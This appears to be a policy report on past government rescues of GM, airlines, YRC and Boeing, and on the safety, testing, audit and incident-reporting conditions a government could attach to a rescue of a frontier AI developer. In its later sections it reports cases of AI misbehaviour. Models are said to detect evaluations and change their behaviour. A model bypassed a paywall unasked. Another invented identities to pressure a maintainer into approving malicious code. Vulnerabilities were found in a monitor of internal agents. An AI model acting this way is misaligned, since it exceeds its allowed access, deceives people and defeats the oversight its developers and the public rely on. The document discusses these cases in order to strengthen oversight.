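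In February 2014 GM began recalling small cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM at first linked the defect to 13 deaths, but a compensation fund later counted at least 124 deaths and 275 injuries (Mealey's, 2016). GM had hired Kenneth Feinberg, the Treasury's former pay overseer, to run the fund.

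GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whose law firm also worked for the company, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, gave the Senate this history:

- Before the first of the cars went into production, a single engineer approved a switch that was far below GM's own specification.
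- In 2004 and 2005, engineers investigated complaints about stalling. They did not realize that the airbags would also fail, so they treated the problem as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the cost.
- In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number. Later investigators could not understand why newer cars had such different accident records.
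- In 2007 people outside GM connected the airbag failures with the switch.
- By 2011 GM staff had noticed the pattern and suspected the switch, and outside lawyers had warned that the company might owe punitive damages. The engineer told the investigators that he had never changed the part.
- In 2013 an expert working for a lawyer who was suing GM took the switches apart and found the change. GM waited another ten months before starting the recall.

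The Treasury owned shares from July 2009 until two months before the recall. During that time GM staff learned enough to act, but the company did not tell the public.

People disagreed about whether GM had been incompetent or dishonest. GM (2014) announced that Valukas had found no conspiracy or cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator. Confusion may explain the early delays, but it doesn't explain the later ones.

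### Why government ownership did not expose the defect

In 2009 the administration said that, as a shareholder, it might set conditions before investing but would then leave daily business to the managers, vote only on directors and other major decisions, and sell its shares as soon as practicable. No government employee would sit on a board. Bloom said the best measure of success was whether taxpayers got their money back.

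The government had good reasons for this restraint. Without it, politicians might have pressed GM to keep a local factory open or buy parts from a favored supplier. The Congressional Oversight Panel also warned that a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company or its other owners, and that a government may breach them if it uses the company to pursue public policy. Officials who want safety duties from an AI developer should therefore put them in the contract before they invest, because they may have little freedom to impose them later as owners.

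A more active shareholder might still have missed the defect. The Treasury had chosen or kept 10 of GM's 13 directors, but the board reportedly never received the internal reports on the switches (Huddleston, *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*, 2014). Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Valukas found top executives knew few details either. If Treasury officials had asked the directors about dangerous defects, they would probably have learned nothing. The engineers who knew about the switch had passed the problem through an "astonishing number of committees", according to Valukas's report, as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas struggled to identify anyone who had made a decision.

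Steven Rattner, who first led the auto team with Bloom, had said that GM's culture was as fundamental to his job as its finances. In 2009 the Panel doubted that a hands-off owner could change that culture just by voting for directors, and the switch case suggests that the Panel was right.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal auto safety regulator, was much better placed than the Treasury to deal with the defect. It could demand information and order a recall, and carmakers had to send it reports of deaths. The Center for Auto Safety argued that those reports had revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004. The regulator considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided both times that its data did not justify a formal investigation. A shareholder that left safety to the regulator would therefore have relied on an agency that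 had also missed the problem.

An AI developer's managers and directors could be just as poorly informed. A developer can alter a model without changing its name, much as GM altered the switch without changing the part number, and worrying test results may never reach the board. As with Lockheed, the government would need its own investigators with access to the company's records.

In some ways an AI defect would be harder to find. The lawyer's expert could take a GM switch apart, but outsiders can't examine the inside of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. AI also has no equivalent of the auto safety agency. But once someone finds a defect, a developer can withdraw the model from its own servers within hours, whereas GM had to reach the owners of 2.6 million cars.

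### How the bankruptcy sale shielded the new GM

A Section 363 sale can pass assets to a buyer "free and clear" of claims against the seller. The new GM accepted responsibility for accidents that happened after the sale, even in older cars, and for repairs under existing warranties. People hurt before the sale could generally claim only against the old GM, which was paying its creditors a fraction of what it owed. Obama had told car buyers that "the United States Government will stand behind your warranty", but the warranties did not compensate people already injured by defective cars.

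Consumer groups, state attorneys general and accident victims objected to the shield in 2009. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale after hearing more than 850 objections in three days. The attorneys general won one concession during the hearing. The new GM agreed to honor claims under state "lemon laws", which protect buyers whose cars the maker repeatedly fails to fix.

The government had a financial interest in shielding the new GM from liability. Lawyers later estimated that the ignition-switch claims could be worth as much as $10 billion (Stoelker 2016, *Second Circuit*). If the new GM had taken on a $10 billion liability in 2009, the Treasury's 61 percent stake could have lost about $6 billion in value.

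After the recall, the new GM argued that the sale order blocked many of the owners' lawsuits. In 2015 the bankruptcy judge largely agreed. According to Goodwin (2016), a law firm on the owners' side, the judge accepted that the owners should have received notice of the sale, but denied most of them relief because he would have approved the same terms anyway to prevent a catastrophic liquidation.

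The Second Circuit reversed him on the ignition-switch claims in July 2016. Old GM knew enough about the claims before the sale that it owed the car owners direct notice, according to *Second Circuit*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The appeals court thought that owners who knew about the sale might have bargained for better terms, as the attorneys general had. The ruling let hundreds of claims go ahead seven years after the sale.

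If a government arranges a similar sale for a bankrupt AI developer, people harmed by its earlier models could face the same barrier. Many might not yet know that a model had harmed them, so notice of the sale would not help. Officials could protect them by requiring the buyer to accept claims over harm from models the developer had already released. The buyer would then offer less for the company, and the government might have to make up the difference.

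## Setting public-interest terms in a hurry: the COVID-19 rescues

In early 2020 Congress had only a few weeks to design a rescue. By April, US airlines were carrying 96 percent fewer passengers than a year earlier. The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, which became law on March 27, gave airlines money to keep their staff, on a few simple terms with fixed end dates. The airlines mostly complied until those dates. Some European governments added climate terms to their airline rescues, but the airlines had already planned much of what they promised. Boeing avoided the US government's terms because investors were lending again after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds.

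### The airline payroll program

Congress funded the program in March 2020, December 2020 and March 2021. It provided $63 billion in total, of which the Treasury distributed $59 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury’s Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). Most of the money was grants. A passenger airline that received more than $100 million had to repay 30 percent of the excess within ten years and give the Treasury warrants worth a tenth of what it owed. For example, an airline that received $1.1 billion kept $800 million, owed $300 million and issued warrants worth $30 million.

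The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Payroll Support to Air Carriers and Contractors* gives the end dates for the first round. Each later round extended those dates for airlines that took more money.

| Term | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No involuntary layoffs, forced unpaid leave or pay cuts | Sept. 30, 2020 | March 31, 2021 | Sept. 30, 2021 |
| No dividends or share buybacks | Sept. 30, 2021 | March 31, 2022 | Sept. 30, 2022 |
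| Limits on high pay | March 24, 2022 | Oct. 1, 2022 | April 1, 2023 |

Airlines also had to keep flying to places the transportation secretary named. The law let the secretary require this until March 1, 2022, but the department's first order expired when the first layoff ban did.

The pay limit was more exact than the "good cause" standard in the bank rescues. Someone who earned more than $3 million in 2019 could receive at most $3 million plus half of the amount above that, so an executive who had made $9 million could get up to $6 million. The U.S. Treasury (2020) applied the limit to any 12 consecutive months, which made it harder to evade by moving a bonus into another calendar year.

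As at Chrysler, the dividend ban was easy to enforce. Southwest announced a new dividend in December 2022, about ten weeks after its last ban expired. Payroll costs were harder to check. Every recipient had to file quarterly compliance reports, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Q&A* (2020), but officials relied on the companies' own figures when they set the grants. By September 2024 the Treasury had recovered nearly $150 million in improper payments.

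### Layoffs before, during and after the ban

The layoff ban began only when a company signed its agreement, so airline caterers and baggage handlers could dismiss workers and then collect money meant to pay them. Salon (2020) traced this to the administration's interpretation of the CARES Act. Four ground-handling companies that had taken $595 million promised to keep their remaining staff only after a House committee reprimanded several of them, according to FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid*. Similarly, an AI developer expecting a rescue could dismiss its safety researchers a week before signing. A ban on such dismissals that starts on the day the company applies would prevent this.

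While the ban was in force, airlines could still encourage employees to leave. Delta's workforce, measured in full-time jobs, fell by 42 percent between January and May 2020. Across the industry, about 50,000 people took early retirement or voluntary departure packages that year, and 100,000 took unpaid leave. Industry employment fell from 456,000 in January to 408,000 in June and 377,000 in December.

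American and United put about 32,000 people on unpaid leave when the ban expired. American also planned to stop flying to 15 small cities once the route requirement ended. Two days before the layoffs, the U.S. Treasury announced new loans to both companies in *Treasury Concludes Loans to Seven Major Airlines* (2020) and supported more payroll aid. The loans did not prevent the layoffs. They required airlines to keep 90 percent of their March staff "to the extent practicable", and that requirement expired on the same day as the ban.

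In December Congress funded a second round and required airlines to recall the workers they had put on unpaid leave. American's employment mostly recovered that month. But early in 2021 American and United warned roughly 27,000 workers that they might lose their jobs when the new ban on layoffs ended, and Congress paid a third time. The fixed dates made the terms clear, but they let the airlines threaten layoffs each time the money was about to run out.

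### What each job cost

The cost of each saved job depends on how many people the airlines would otherwise have dismissed. If the $15.7 billion second round saved only the 32,000 jobs that American and United had suspended, it cost about $490,000 per job for four months of protection. If it saved every airline job that existed in December 2020, it cost about $42,000 per job. The true figure is between the two, probably much closer to the higher one, because airlines would have kept most of their workers to keep flying. Both estimates count the full $15.7 billion, although airlines have to repay roughly a quarter of it.

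The large airlines also had other ways to stay in business. Several together raised more than $50 billion privately between March and September 2020. Delta borrowed $9 billion at an average of 4.75 percent, partly by pledging its frequent-flyer program. United and Delta had kept flying through earlier bankruptcies. The Congressional Budget Office points out that money is interchangeable, so some of the benefit may have gone to shareholders and lenders even though the law reserved the grants for wages.

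The case for the first round is stronger than for the other two. In March 2020 nobody knew how long the collapse in travel would last, and the grants made it easier for airlines to borrow. By December the largest airlines had shown that private investors would lend to them.

Through a separate program, Congress offered airlines and related businesses up to $29 billion in loans, but they borrowed less than $2 billion, partly because the loans had strict terms and the grants were available. United could have borrowed $7.5 billion but took only $520 million and repaid it within seven months. Being able to borrow the rest may still have reassured United's other lenders.

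### Climate terms in the European airline rescues

France provided €7 billion to Air France in 2020, made up of €4 billion in guarantees on bank loans and a €3 billion loan. Its finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called environmental goals an essential condition of the loan. The main terms, which Agence Europe and AviTrader reported, have had quite different results:

- **Short routes.** Where a train took less than two and a half hours, Air France could keep domestic flights only for passengers connecting at a hub. It dropped routes such as Paris Orly to Bordeaux. But its domestic network had lost €200 million in 2019, according to The National, so it had its own reasons to cut them.
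- **Domestic emissions.** Air France was to halve its carbon dioxide emissions from domestic flights by the end of 2024. Whether it did so is unclear.
- **Efficiency.** It was to halve its emissions per passenger-kilometer by 2030, compared with 2005. Air France-KLM, its parent, had announced much the same target before the rescue.
- **Fuel.** It was to aim for 2 percent sustainable fuel by 2025. The European Union later required fuel suppliers to meet the same percentage for all airlines.

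The company's total emissions are a poor measure of progress toward the domestic target because most of them come from long-haul flights. Air France's direct emissions, including those from long-haul flights, fell from 16.2 million tonnes in 2019 (Air France, *Stratégie et objectifs développement durable*) to 15.3 million in 2024 (Air France, 2025).

National figures are more useful but still inconclusive. The French government's environmental planning office, the Secrétariat général à la planification écologique, put domestic aviation emissions from all airlines at 5.0 million tonnes in 2019 and, in a very rough estimate, 4.4 million in 2024. If other airlines' emissions did not change, Air France could have halved its own only if they started at about 1.2 million tonnes. That is possible, since the campaign group Transport & Environment (2020) put Air France's emissions from all flights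 within Europe at 2.5 million tonnes in 2019. A term requiring Air France to publish its domestic emissions every year would have shown whether it halved them.

Le Maire promised to make sure the airline respected the route limits, but campaigners called the climate terms non-binding. The European Commission, which had to approve the aid, left the climate terms to France. When France put more money into Air France in 2021, the Commission itself required the airline to give up about 18 takeoff and landing slots a day at Orly, according to DW's *EU greenlights €4 billion aid plan for Air France* (2021). The Spanish airline Vueling took them over later that year. The slots were easy to count, and the Commission could refuse to approve the aid unless Air France gave them up.

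The Netherlands rescued KLM, the other half of the group, and appointed an outside monitor to check whether the airline complied with the rescue terms. He reported that KLM had failed to meet several of them, including one on cutting costs. A monitor can expose a breach, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

The short-route term had the most lasting effect, because France extended it to every airline by law. The Commission later ruled the law legal, according to Aviation Week's *European Commission Approves French Domestic Short-Flight Ban*. Air France-KLM finished repaying its guaranteed bank loans in 2023, but the law still applies. It also stops rivals from starting the flights that Air France gave up. The exemption for connecting passengers limits how many flights the law removes.

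Austria gave Austrian Airlines, a Lufthansa subsidiary, €450 million in grants and guaranteed loans. Austrian Airlines said it agreed to halve its emissions within Austria by 2030 and to improve fuel efficiency by 1.5 percent a year. The airline industry had already adopted the same efficiency goal in 2009. The company also agreed to move short-haul passengers to trains if the railway was adequate and the journey to Vienna Airport took "considerably less than three hours". AirlineGeeks (2020) called this requirement vague. Austrian replaced its Vienna–Salzburg flights with trains that summer.

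Austria could nominate members of the company's supervisory board, and a separate commitment on the airline's bases carried penalties, according to The National. In 2024 the company began fitting a drag-reducing film to some long-haul aircraft and passed an environmental audit, Lufthansa Group's *Austrian Airlines* reports. Those steps help with fuel efficiency, but the main emissions deadline is four years away, and the airline has already repaid the loan.

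Germany's €9 billion rescue of Lufthansa was 20 times as large as Austria's and had no climate terms, according to Fortune (2020). Germany took a 20 percent stake and sold its last shares in September 2022, at a profit of €760 million. Lufthansa later set a target of cutting emissions per tonne-kilometer by 30.6 percent between 2019 and 2030. Air France's current target is a 30 percent cut per passenger-kilometer over the same period. The similarity suggests that the French efficiency term changed little, since Lufthansa set nearly the same target without one.

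### YRC's national security loan

The CARES Act also set aside $17 billion for businesses "critical to maintaining national security", but did not define the phrase. YRC Worldwide, a trucking company that later renamed itself Yellow, received a $700 million loan from this money in July 2020. YRC had struggled financially for years before the pandemic and was at risk of bankruptcy before the loan.

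The Treasury's main tests were whether a company had a top-priority defense contract or a top-secret security clearance for its facilities. YRC met neither, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2023), created to monitor the lending. YRC qualified under a catch-all clause that let the defense secretary certify it.

Defense officials first planned to certify YRC, although their own analysis indicated that other trucking companies could replace it. They changed their minds because the Justice Department was suing the company for allegedly overbilling the military. A day after learning of the change, the Treasury asked for an urgent call with Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who certified YRC the day of the call. The company had spent $570,000 on lobbying that year, after spending nothing in 2019.

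Officials approved the loan before they had finished writing the program's procedures. They also set no measurable goals for it, according to the special inspector general for pandemic spending (SIGPR, *Audit of the U.S. Department of the Treasury’s Process*, 2023). The loan restricted pay, dividends, buybacks and job cuts, which have little to do with national security. Congress narrowed the definition of an eligible business in December 2020.

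Yellow went bankrupt in August 2023, and the government's 30 percent stake became worthless, though the company repaid the loan after selling its property. An AI developer that rents most of its computers would have much less to sell. But if it supplied the military, it could make a stronger claim than a trucking company to be "critical to national security." A rescue law that leaves that phrase undefined would be easy to interpret too broadly.

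### Boeing and the promise to buy corporate bonds

Boeing was an obvious candidate for the national security money. In March 2020 its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said he wanted the government to support the credit markets but not to own shares in the company. If the aid came with too many terms, he said, "you take a different course", according to Bloomberg's *Boeing CEO Says He’d Resist Aid If U.S. Demands an Equity Stake*.

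On March 23 the Federal Reserve gave him the support he wanted by promising to buy corporate bonds. That day, companies with investment-grade ratings had to pay about 4 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. By the end of April the difference was about 2 points, although the Fed had not yet bought any corporate bonds. It eventually bought only about $14 billion, out of a possible $750 billion. The timing suggests that the promise mattered a great deal, although Congress's spending and the Fed's interest-rate cuts also helped.

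On April 30 Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds, some not due for 40 years, and said it would not seek government aid for now (AIN's *Boeing Passes on CARES Act Funding With $25B Bond* (2020)). Boeing partly credited the federal measures for investors' interest, Rappler reported. It was also using some of the CARES Act's tax relief, according to Air Cargo Next. Yet it gave up no shares and accepted no limits on layoffs. The day before the sale, it announced plans to cut about 10 percent of its workforce.

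Companies whose bonds the Fed did buy also had few duties. The CARES Act's limits on pay, dividends and buybacks applied to direct loans, whereas the Fed bought existing bonds from investors. It first planned to ask companies to certify their eligibility, but in June it began buying the bonds of a broad range of companies without asking them to apply. This made the program faster and spared companies the stigma of asking for help, but it also removed the Fed's chance to ask for something in return.

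A broad rescue would weaken the government's bargaining position with an AI company in the same way. The data-center company in the earlier example must refinance $20 billion for five years. When private lenders wanted 14 percent, a federal guarantee that let it borrow at 6 percent was worth about $6.1 billion. If the Fed promised to buy data-center bonds and the private rate fell to 8 percent, the guarantee would save the company only $400 million a year, or about $1.5 billion in present value. The company would then refuse any conditions that cost it more than that.

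Officials who want safety conditions from particular companies should therefore try to agree on them before announcing help for the whole market. They may not have time in a panic, because each week of delay could push more borrowers into default. A law covering every developer, as France's short-flight limit covers every airline, would bind even a company that, like Boeing, never asked for government money.

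## Choosing safety and transparency conditions for an AI company

Frontier developers already have some safety duties under state and European law. A rescue whose conditions only repeat those duties wastes bargaining power, because the government pays for what the law already requires. Officials should therefore check existing law before choosing conditions.

### What developers must already do

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
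|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; protect some whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much like SB 53, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
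| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents; companies that sign the code also send their frameworks to EU officials and usually bring in outside evaluators |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government review before release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |

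A safety framework is a company's own policy for finding and limiting severe risks. California can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises, so it can obey the law by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The study judged documents rather than behavior, and some companies have probably improved their frameworks since.

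The federal measures are weaker. Six companies signed the September accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

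A developer will probably ask for little in return for accepting duties it has publicly endorsed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI supported yearly outside audits, security rules for model weights, and mandatory government testing of the most capable models before release. It did not want the testers to be able to block a release, while Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could. But both companies were describing rules for the whole industry, and either might resist a rule that applied only to itself.

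One good reason to put an existing duty into a rescue contract anyway is that the contract would still bind the rescued company if Congress overrode state laws on the same risks before a federal system was ready to replace them. OpenAI wants Congress to override those laws, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the company's proposal, warns that such a gap could happen.

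### Testing before release and before internal use

A testing condition could require the developer to give outside testers each new model, including a version without safeguards, 30 days before release. The developer could release the model only after receiving the testers' report and answering it in writing. The natural choice to do the checking is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, or a contractor it approves.

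The testers should also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested. GM's investigators had no such check after an engineer changed the ignition switch but kept its part number.

Testers' salaries are a small part of the cost. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, a 30-day wait could cost the developer up to $1 billion. The developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of updates, each too small to count as a new model, so the contract should specify how much change triggers another test. OpenAI's proposal would also let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement's effectiveness would then depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish tests on time.

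A good test result may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. It is much easier for an outsider to confirm that a test took place than to confirm that the model will behave the same way afterwards.

Testing before internal use matters because developers' own staff use the newest models before the public does, and those models sometimes have broad access to company systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working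 systems, but METR had not verified this.

Internal use has no public launch date, so a developer could call months of everyday use an experiment. The contract should name an event that leaves a record, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person's approval. Inspectors could check access logs for that date. Delaying internal use would probably hurt the company more than delaying release, since it would slow the company's own research as well as its sales.

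### Audits and reports on AI-run research

An audit condition would require an outside firm to check every year whether the developer had kept its safety promises. The auditor would need to choose which logs to read and which employees to interview. The audits might cost a few million dollars a year and take up staff time. Khan notes that the audits OpenAI proposes would test a company against its own framework, so a company with a vague framework would pass easily. A rescue contract should therefore list the practices the auditor must check.

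Auditors also lack good methods for assessing the most serious dangers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests for this, but can't yet say with much confidence what the results mean.

Officials could use two further reports to judge how fast a developer is advancing. In one, the developer would state its total computing use each quarter, divided into training, research and serving customers. Officials could compare the total with cloud suppliers' bills and electricity records, which would make a large training run hard to hide. The division between uses is easier to manipulate, because the same chips can do all three. The developer already keeps most of this information, and its main worry would be leaks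 to competitors.

The other report would cover how much of the developer's research is done by AI and how much that speeds up the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on this, on how well people oversee AI agents, and on how the company allocates its computing power. The figures are easy to produce but, as METR's work at Anthropic shows, difficult to check.

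### What METR found at Anthropic, and what readers could not see

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

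This access let METR correct the impression Anthropic had given the public. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but that it was relying on what it expected from future models.

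METR could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and said it used this right to avoid helping other developers. The public version relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. But that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's method, and falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that the speed-up was small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

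METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. These terms were better than the earlier ones described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which allowed Anthropic to stop publication altogether, though it didn't do so. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), which came between the two sets of terms, announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's.

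All of this access depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR takes no cash from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

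Gyges wrote before the November report, and METR has been more willing to criticize Anthropic than he expected. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier company report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But he is right that METR lacks authority. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could not insist on finishing the check.

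A rescue contract could fix much of this. The government could pay the evaluators, and the contract could give them the right to finish any check they had started. Khan suggests that developers file a complete, confidential version of their reports with a regulator, which would let officials see evidence left out of the public version. Khan also suggests that someone independent settle disputes over what is left out.

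### A share of spending for safety research

A government could require a developer to devote, for example, 10 percent of its research computing to safety. If the company uses $20 billion of research computing a year and already devotes 4 percent to safety, the condition would shift another $1.2 billion of computing a year away from work that might earn more.

The company could meet much of that target by relabeling projects as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell. Accountants can add up the spending on each project, but somebody with technical knowledge has to decide which projects count. The contract could name a panel of outside researchers to do this, and could exclude work the company would need for its products anyway.

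Anthropic dropped METR's check, so its published figures on computing are no substitute for an outside review. Even an accurately reported 10 percent of computing could go to poor research. A better condition might require the developer to give outside safety researchers a fixed amount of computing and access to its models, because the researchers would notice if it didn't.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

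SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Two incidents that Bot Mutiny describes probably fall outside that definition. Anthropic confirmed that Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked, to collect vote totals from Georgia during an internal project. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another Anthropic model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it found no evidence of harm outside the test.

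A rescue could require the developer to report within 72 hours any theft of model weights and any case in which a model got around a restriction or deceived staff, including during testing and internal use. An agency would compare the reports with samples of the company's logs. Reporting is inexpensive, though it can embarrass the company, but an agency that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing happened or the company failed to report it. Disputes over definitions can also last for years. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies had to report.

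Employees can expose what a company leaves out of its disclosures. SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical risks. A rescue contract could extend them to every employee, contractor and outside evaluator, and let all of them report directly to the government. Inspectors could check that employment and severance agreements don't forbid this. They would find it harder to prove that a company fired someone for speaking up, since managers can give another reason, but confidential interviews with people who have left would help. These protections would place almost no burden on a company that isn't hiding anything.

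### Security and safekeeping for the weights

The research institute RAND has published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. The government could require a developer to reach level 4, which is meant to withstand most operations by capable foreign intelligence agencies, within a year. It could also hire a team of attackers to try to steal a dummy file, and require the developer to list every system and person able to copy the real weights.

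Requiring an AI company to certify that its model weights are secure could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and slow down researchers who need the weights. A developer could also certify one well-protected data center while keeping copies in weaker ones, particularly if it rents computers from several suppliers, so the certificate should cover every copy. Covering every copy would also protect any loan secured on the weights.

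Safekeeping covers what happens to the model weights if the rescue fails. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of each major model with a custodian, keep a register of all other copies, and agree not to transfer any copy to a buyer that lacks adequate security. The custodian could compare the fingerprints of the deposited file and the model in use to check that the developer had not deposited an old version. This arrangement costs little, but it creates one more copy that could be stolen.

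Bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce terms that take effect only when a company files for bankruptcy, so the deposit and the limits on transfer should apply from the day the government lends. Taking the weights as collateral would strengthen the government's position in court, but a judge might still approve a sale over the government's objections if it got its money back.

### The right to order a pause

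The most demanding condition would let a named official delay a release, or stop a training run, for up to 60 days. The official would have to give a safety reason in writing, which is one protection against misuse. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a training pause is much harder to confirm. A developer could continue the run under another name, so officials would need records from all of its computing suppliers.

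OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 shows a company accepting something similar in return for official consent. Its nonprofit parent controlled the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charitable assets. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn the business into a more conventional company. It also had a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year. The attorneys general agreed in October on terms that included these:

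- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair can attend the business's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

These duties do not end when the company repays a loan. But the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares. The nonprofit therefore loses money when the committee delays a profitable model. The chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so the public can't tell whether its power has made any difference. A rescue contract that includes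 a similar committee should require the committee to report each decision to the government, including decisions to allow a release.

The attorneys general could withhold consent with little harm to the public, but officials deciding whether to rescue a company about to run out of cash may be far less willing to say no.

### Which conditions are easiest to verify

The table runs from the easiest condition to verify to the hardest. The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows could reasonably change places.

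| Condition | What an outsider can confirm | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safekeeping of weights | The custodian holds the file and can test it | Low |
| Pause on a release | The model is or isn't on sale | Very high if used |
| Testing before release | The test happened, though not that the model is safe | Depends on the wait |
| Total computing use | The total matches suppliers' bills | Low |
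| Security for weights | Hired attackers failed, at least this time | High |
| Testing before internal use | Logs show when staff started using the model | High |
| Yearly audit | The company followed the listed procedures | Low |
| Whistleblower protection | Contracts allow reports, though retaliation may be hidden | Very low |
| Pause on training | Known suppliers show no large run | Very high if used |
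| Incident reports | Reported incidents are real, but others may be missing | Low |
| Reports on AI-run research | The figures match the data, but their meaning is disputed | Low |
| Share of spending on safety | The money was spent, but perhaps not on safety | High |

A condition that is easy to verify is not always worth having. Safekeeping would not make a running model less dangerous, whereas incident reports could reveal a serious problem early even if some incidents go unreported. Some of the weaker conditions also work better together. For example, a manager who knows that any employee can report an incident has more reason to report it first.

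In the bargaining example at the start, a company would accept conditions costing up to $3 billion. Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, computing reports and safekeeping might together cost less than $100 million, and a security program could cost another $500 million. That leaves about $2.4 billion, enough for two 30-day testing periods for models that earn $1 billion a month, but not for a 60-day pause as well. The official would do best to secure the cheap terms first, then decide whether to use the rest for testing or a right to pause.

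### AI Now's conditions for federal support

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposes rescuing AI companies. But it has also drawn up demands for companies that already receive federal help. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* concentrates on data centers:

- **Energy.** Data centers would use only new renewable power, at every hour of the day. They would pay all the costs of serving them and could not use diesel generators.
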